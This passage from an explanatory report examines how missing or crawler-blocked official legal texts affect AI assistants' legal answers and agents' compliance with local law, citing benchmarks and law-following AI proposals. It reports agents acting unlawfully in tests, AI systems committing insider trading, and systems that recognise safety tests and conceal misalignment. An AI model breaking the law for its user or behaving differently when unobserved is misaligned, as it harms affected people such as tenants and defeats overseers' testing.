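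How often a model cites official sources can depend more on the subject than on any general preference for or against them. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked a model with web search to recommend local services. For nursing homes, 35.8% of its citations were to government sites, mostly a federal comparison website. For doctors, the figure was 0.3%, and the answers relied on marketing and booking pages. On legal questions, assistants may likewise cite official texts where these are prominent in search results and commentary where they are not.

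### Error rates with retrieval

The best-known early test of legal research tools, by Magesh and colleagues, found that tools from large legal publishers, including LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, still made things up despite using retrieval. They gave false or unsupported content over 17% of the time, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, puts the highest rate at 33%. Blocked crawlers are an unlikely cause, because these companies own or license huge legal collections. *SoK* explains that a retrieved passage can be on topic but lack the needed fact, or can conflict with another passage.

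Later results are better. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 questions on American law without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal research tools and ChatGPT with web search scored 74–78% overall, compared with 69% for practising lawyers working without AI. ChatGPT's answers were as accurate as those of the legal tools, at 80%. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, which may have made the results look better. Models released since the test in July 2025 probably do better.

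The legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid authorities. In *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, the project's lead, Tara Waters, says ChatGPT tended to rely on broad web material instead of statutes and cases. When asked which states require a standard form for hospital financial aid, it correctly named two of the three states but cited only an article. But ChatGPT cited better sources than the legal tools on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it could search the open web while they often searched only their own databases.

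In eight cases ChatGPT said it could not find the right document, and it sometimes answered from memory instead. Vals AI does not report whether any of the missing documents were on sites that block crawlers. Still, these cases show that an assistant can fall back on its training when retrieval fails, which is when a gap in that training matters most.

Errors remain even when a tool has the complete official text. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems by combining two search methods with four models, then tested them on 149 questions about the GDPR in English and 168 about a national civil code in French. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%.

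| System | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with keyword search | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 with search by meaning | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with keyword search | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with search by meaning | 48.3% | 32.1% |

Changing only the search method raised GPT-5's rate on the GDPR by 16 points, so the search method can matter as much as the choice of model. Most faulty answers contained just one bad claim. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and only 1.5% of them were unsupported.

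The exact rates warrant some caution. A stricter measure, meant to count only claims that the evidence contradicts, should never exceed the broader one, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code it is 16.6%, compared with 8.3% for the broader measure. The models are also old by now, and Llama 3.1 8B was small even when it was released.

The paper also reports many errors on questions with a false assumption, such as how to claim a right that doesn't exist, in a separate set written by legal experts. Questions phrased as a citizen might ask them generally produced more errors than those phrased as a lawyer would, so a tenant is likely to get worse answers than a tenancy lawyer, even from the same database.

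### Does retrieval make training gaps unimportant?

There is a good case that live retrieval fills the gap for many questions. A model that reads the current regulation doesn't need to have memorised it, and a memorised version would often be out of date. Fewer sites bar ChatGPT's retrieval agent than its training crawler. In the Vals test, a general assistant with web search was as accurate as specialised tools. If a ministry publishes its regulations on an open, well-indexed site, blocking training crawlers probably does little harm to users whose assistants search before answering.

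Live retrieval can't fill the gap where the publisher blocks it too. NZLII forbids retrieval as well as training, and a ban on all robots can stop any agent that obeys it. A block on search engines can unintentionally have much the same effect, since an assistant can't open a page it doesn't find. Judgments published only on a single closed site are the most likely to be missing from training data, and they are often the hardest to retrieve too.

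A model also needs some legal knowledge to search well. One question in the Vals test concerned a "sponsor" who sells through an "unlicensed broker" in California. The lawyers recognized it as a securities question and scored 100%. Some of the AI tools treated it as a real estate question or cited the wrong provisions, although the right statute was freely available online. The AI scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

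*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested whether models could identify the statute that governs a question, separately from whether they answered correctly. Among a Qwen model's correct answers, 23.3% failed to cite the governing civil-law statute when the model had identified it, compared with 64.1% when it had not. The paper describes this as an association, not a causal effect. But a model that links a question to the wrong statute may well search for the wrong statute too.

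Finding a real statute or judgment through search may not settle a legal question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation supports an answer only if the source applies to the place, date and kind of dispute in question. A model that has already learned how a country's courts and statutes fit together is better able to check this than one that first encounters them in search results.

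Connectors could solve much of the access problem, but the ones described here mostly serve American law. Developers who want an assistant to look up US regulations and judgments can use GPO, CourtListener or Thomson Reuters. English judgments have an official interface, with a licence for bulk analysis. AustLII and CanLII have their own AI projects, but neither makes its collection available to a general assistant such as ChatGPT the way CourtListener does.

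Building a connector is probably not the main obstacle. Mendoza and colleagues built theirs on top of existing interfaces, so a country that already offers its statutes through such interfaces would have most of the work done. For AustLII's judgments, AI systems would first need permission to read them, and the courts that supply the judgments may have a say in whether to grant it.

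## What gaps in legal knowledge mean for models expected to obey local law

Some AI systems now answer questions about law and also act on what they know about it. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, may draft a lease, collect a deposit or delete a customer's data. Developers and legal scholars want agents to stay within the law. Both groups assume that an agent can find out what the law requires, but few of their rules and proposals specify which country's law applies.

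### What developers and scholars expect of models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. The top-level rules override business and user requests and are partly meant to keep models from breaking the law. The February 2025 version, quoted in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), requires models to "comply with applicable laws" and forbids them from taking illegal actions or producing illegal content. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to this rule in the August 2026 update, though they mention some small edits without describing them.

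The word "applicable" doesn't specify which country's law counts. OpenAI says it may adapt its models to local laws and promises to be open about significant changes. But some of the Model Spec's examples don't depend on any country's statutes. If a user in Brooklyn wants an advertisement for a roommate, the model should refuse to write "no white people" but may write "no parents". The sample refusal calls the first advertisement discriminatory without mentioning New York or federal housing law.

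The Model Spec also has general instructions for cases of doubt, but none deals specifically with doubt about the law. A model should ask questions when a task depends on what the user wants, express uncertainty about facts, and do nothing if two top-level rules conflict.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the equivalent document for Claude, although some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the constitution as incorporating legal principles and OpenAI's document as explicitly requiring legal compliance. It also notes that the original constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and that the revised one does not. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) appears to criticise this change, calling the omission regrettable because people use Claude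 worldwide and states have limited capacity or interest in regulating it. Human rights standards could at least give Claude a common minimum where it doesn't know the local law.

Anthropic may add more specific guidelines, for example on where to draw the line on legal advice. But according to Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, it is unclear what sources these guidelines draw on. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the guidelines account for differences between countries.

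O'Keefe and colleagues propose that legislators require some AI agents to be "law-following", meaning that they refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the assumption in agency law that human agents have an independent duty to obey the law. The proposal focuses on high-stakes uses, especially in government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that agents should have to obey every law, since it matters much more that they refrain from murder than from jaywalking. None of the ten questions in their research agenda is about how an agent should choose between two countries' laws.

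When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own reading, but this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would decide, setting aside any ability it has to bribe the judge or hide evidence. It could also consult a human lawyer in hard cases, though doing so for every legal question would make it much less efficient.

To predict a court's decision, an agent needs to know the court's earlier judgments. In Australia, the agent would depend on judgments that AustLII blocks crawlers from reading. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that judgments often leave out part of the reasoning, so even full access would not make prediction reliable.

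Kolt and colleagues give the fullest discussion of which country's law should count. The options they list include where the AI system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, its user or the people its actions affect are located. They do not choose between these options or say whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. The choice matters when, for example, a landlord in Singapore uses an American model running on servers in Ireland to let a flat in Auckland. New Zealand law would normally govern the tenancy, so an agent that went by the location of its user or its servers would apply the wrong law.

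O'Keefe and colleagues report that a draft of the EU's code of practice listed "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that developers should consider as a possible systemic risk. Developers who sign the final code commit to obeying robots.txt, so they may have to keep their training crawlers away from the official text of laws their models should respect.

### Four conditions for following a law

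An agent can reliably follow a local law only if it meets four conditions:

1. It identifies which country's or region's law applies.
2. It knows what that law requires.
3. It knows the current version.
4. It is disposed to follow the law, even when its user would prefer otherwise.

Missing official text mainly makes the second and third conditions harder to meet. It affects the first less because an address often settles which country's law applies, though the text can still matter when a statute defines which tenancies it covers. It has no direct effect on the fourth, because an agent that ignores the laws it knows will not start obeying them after reading more law.

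### How an agent can collect an unlawful deposit

Suppose the imaginary ministry has lowered its cap on rental deposits from two months' rent to one, for leases signed on or after 1 March. Under the same regulation, any cleaning fee the tenant pays in advance counts towards the cap. A landlord who charges 1,500 a month tells an agent in English, "Draw up a lease for my flat and collect the usual deposit."

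If a landlord asks an agent to fill in a lease without naming a country, the agent may wrongly assume American rules. Across all the instructions that Wang and Suresh tested, Gemini 3 Flash assumed American rules in 53.9% of its responses to English prompts and GPT-5.4 in 25.0%. A chatbot can avoid choosing by comparing several countries, but an agent has to enter one amount in the lease. This makes it much like the models that had to give a single answer, which assumed American rules about three times as often. An agent that can see the flat's address should do much better.

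Such mistakes also seem to happen in practice. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season that accountants in Canada were correcting AI-generated advice based on American tax rules.

**Missing content.** Suppose the agent has identified the right country and has learned from a newspaper that the cap is one month's rent. It collects a deposit of 1,500 and a cleaning fee of 200, which puts the landlord 200 over the cap. The newspaper stated the cap correctly but didn't mention that cleaning fees count toward it. Blocking crawlers from an official source makes this kind of error more likely, because models then have to learn the law from commentary.

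If an agent learned the whole regulation before the amendment, its training includes the rule on cleaning fees, but it still applies the outdated two-month cap. For a lease signed on 10 March, it collects 3,000, which is 1,500 too much. A property company using it for 200 such flats would collect 300,000 unlawfully. An agent that learned the new cap without its starting date would make the opposite error, refusing to collect two months' rent on a lease signed on 20 February even though the landlord may still take it.

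Even an agent that fully intended to obey the law would make all these mistakes. The fourth condition fails only if the agent knows the correct cap and the landlord persuades it to collect more. Opening the official source to crawlers would not prevent that failure.

### What experiments show about compliance

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break EU law when a user makes an innocent request. The researchers wrote 60 requests in six areas, including data protection, copyright and consumer protection, and reworded them to make 600 in total. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, depending on the settings it chose when calling a software tool. The researchers compared these settings with a list of unlawful choices, each backed by a citation to legislation.

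Among seven models tested with ten runs per request, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully most often, in 55.3% of runs, and Qwen3 14B least often, in 38.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 49.5%. The margins of error for the best and worst models overlap slightly, so the ranking is uncertain. Larger models did not consistently do better. The smallest of three Qwen models scored 52.7%, higher than the versions with about two and four times as many parameters.

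These rates may understate how lawfully the models behaved, because the researchers excluded any run in which the agent did not call the required tool, even if it held back because the action seemed illegal. In the worst area, only about 30% of runs remained. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The team then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant legislation and told it to comply, which made a negligible difference. This suggests that a lack of legal knowledge was not the main cause of the model's unlawful actions, though the estimate is imprecise and covers only one model.

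Alrajeh's test is less informative about law that a model has never learned. The models cited the GDPR accurately, so they seem to know at least some EU law very well. Giving a model a text that it may already know can't show how much the text would help with an unfamiliar law.

Other evidence suggests that a model's disposition, as well as its legal knowledge, affects whether it obeys the law. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI systems engaged in insider trading, a well-known crime that is unlikely to be missing from training data.

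Lichkovski and colleagues list twelve benchmarks for agents, including their own. Nine are not based on any particular jurisdiction's law, two cover China and one covers the EU, so none compares an agent's compliance in different countries. It is therefore unknown whether agents break the law more often in countries whose law they know poorly.

Researchers could test this by giving agents the same data protection tasks under EU and Saudi law, with and without the legal text. Suppose the text raised compliance by 2 percentage points under EU law and by 20 points under Saudi law. The 18-point difference would be a rough estimate of how much unlawful behaviour comes from agents knowing Saudi law less well than EU law. For a New Zealand version, researchers would have to get the statutes from somewhere other than NZLII, which forbids people to use its collection to evaluate AI systems.

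### Can a model respect law it never learned?

A model can comply with a law it never learned. It may do so by luck, for example because the landlord happens to ask for a lawful deposit, or it can read the law when it needs it. People concerned about blocked sources therefore have a more convincing argument if they say that such a model won't follow the law reliably, rather than that it can't follow it at all.

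One objection is that the deployer, the company offering the model to users, can supply the rules. Kolt and colleagues suggest putting legal requirements in a model's standing instructions or connecting it to a regularly updated database for each jurisdiction. This would work well for a property company operating in one country. It could write the one-month cap into the agent's instructions and change it in minutes, whereas retraining would be slow and expensive.

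But this leaves the deployer to learn the law instead of the model, and the deployer must know that the rule exists and notice when it changes. For a general assistant, the deployer would have to do this for every country and subject. Some sources also restrict deployers. NZLII bans using its texts as input to an AI system, which covers a company that pastes a statute from NZLII into an agent's instructions.

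Another objection is that a model can ask or look up what it doesn't know. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask for the user's location, or begin by stating which country an answer covers. This is an easy way to reduce errors about which country's law applies. Asking the user helps less with the content of the law, because a tenant who knew the cap would not need to ask about it. Searching works better if the model can access the official page and finds the right version.

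An agent also has to realise that there is a rule to look up. The landlord in the example asks for "the usual deposit", which doesn't sound like a legal question. An agent may check the deposit rule if it knows that many countries cap deposits, but it has no particular reason to search for the rule on cleaning fees if it has never come across it. A developer could reduce the problem by having agents check the law before every contract or payment, though this would slow them down.

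Another fair objection is that many important norms are much the same everywhere. A model doesn't need a particular country's criminal code to learn that theft and fraud are wrong. According to Kolt and colleagues, new AI laws in California and New York refer to conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Blocking crawlers from a gazette is unlikely to make a model ignorant of these crimes.

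This objection greatly narrows the argument. Missing official text matters most for caps, deadlines, forms and exceptions, which a model can't work out from general morality. Most of these aren't the laws that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about most, but someone who is given the wrong deadline can lose a tax refund or the right to appeal against an eviction. Government AI agents will apply many such rules, but a government can give its own agents the text even if its website blocks crawlers.

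The last objection is that an agent's disposition matters more than its knowledge. The results for EU law support this, because agents often acted unlawfully even though models seem to know that law well. But knowledge becomes more valuable as agents become more obedient. Let j, c, u and d be the probabilities that an agent meets the four conditions in order, each assuming that it has met the earlier ones. The probability that it knowingly follows the law is then:

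P = j × c × u × d

The figures below are invented. The agent identifies the right country 90% of the time, and opening the official source raises both its knowledge of the content (c) and its knowledge of the current version (u).

| Official source | c | u | P if the agent obeys 55% of the time | P if the agent obeys 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.90 | 0.80 | 36% | 62% |
| Open | 0.98 | 0.98 | 48% | 82% |

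Opening the source raises the less obedient agent's rate by 12 percentage points and the more obedient agent's by about 21. Making the agent more obedient helps more than opening the source does for either agent, which supports the objection. But with the source closed, even an agent that always obeyed would knowingly follow the law only 65% of the time. If developers make agents more obedient, gaps in legal knowledge will account for a larger share of the remaining violations.

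Developers may also find it hard to tell whether an agent is disposed to obey the law. Kolt and colleagues note that some AI systems recognise safety tests and sometimes conceal that they are misaligned, so an agent could behave lawfully in a test and differently once deployed. Examiners can more easily check whether an agent knows the current deposit cap, as long as they have the current text of the law.

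The objections show that a model needs enough background to recognise a legal question and a way to read the current law when it acts, but it doesn't need to learn every law in training.

### Who bears the cost of closed sources

In the deposit example, the tenant pays 1,500 too much and may never learn that an AI system set the amount. O'Keefe and colleagues observe in the workshop report that whoever an agent works for can often be held liable by a person harmed by the agent's unlawful act. But a tenant who doesn't know the cap has no reason to complain, and a landlord who trusted the agent may face a claim for a mistake he could not easily have noticed.

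Gaps in a model's legal knowledge also harm people who ask it about their own rights. Wang and Suresh argue that users usually have to detect for themselves when an answer is based on the wrong country's law. The risk is greatest for people who know little about local institutions and write in another language, such as recent immigrants. The study did not measure how often users notice the mistake or act on it. Large companies can protect themselves better because they can pay for legal databases and have lawyers check an agent's work.

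Blocking AI crawlers from statutes, unlike blocking them from judgments, protects no one's privacy, and it harms tenants, small landlords and other people without lawyers. Developers probably have little commercial reason to fix the problem in a small country. If New Zealand accounts for a tiny share of a company's users, poor answers about its tenancy law will cost the company little, while getting permission from the New Zealand Legal Information Institute (NZLII) would require a written agreement.
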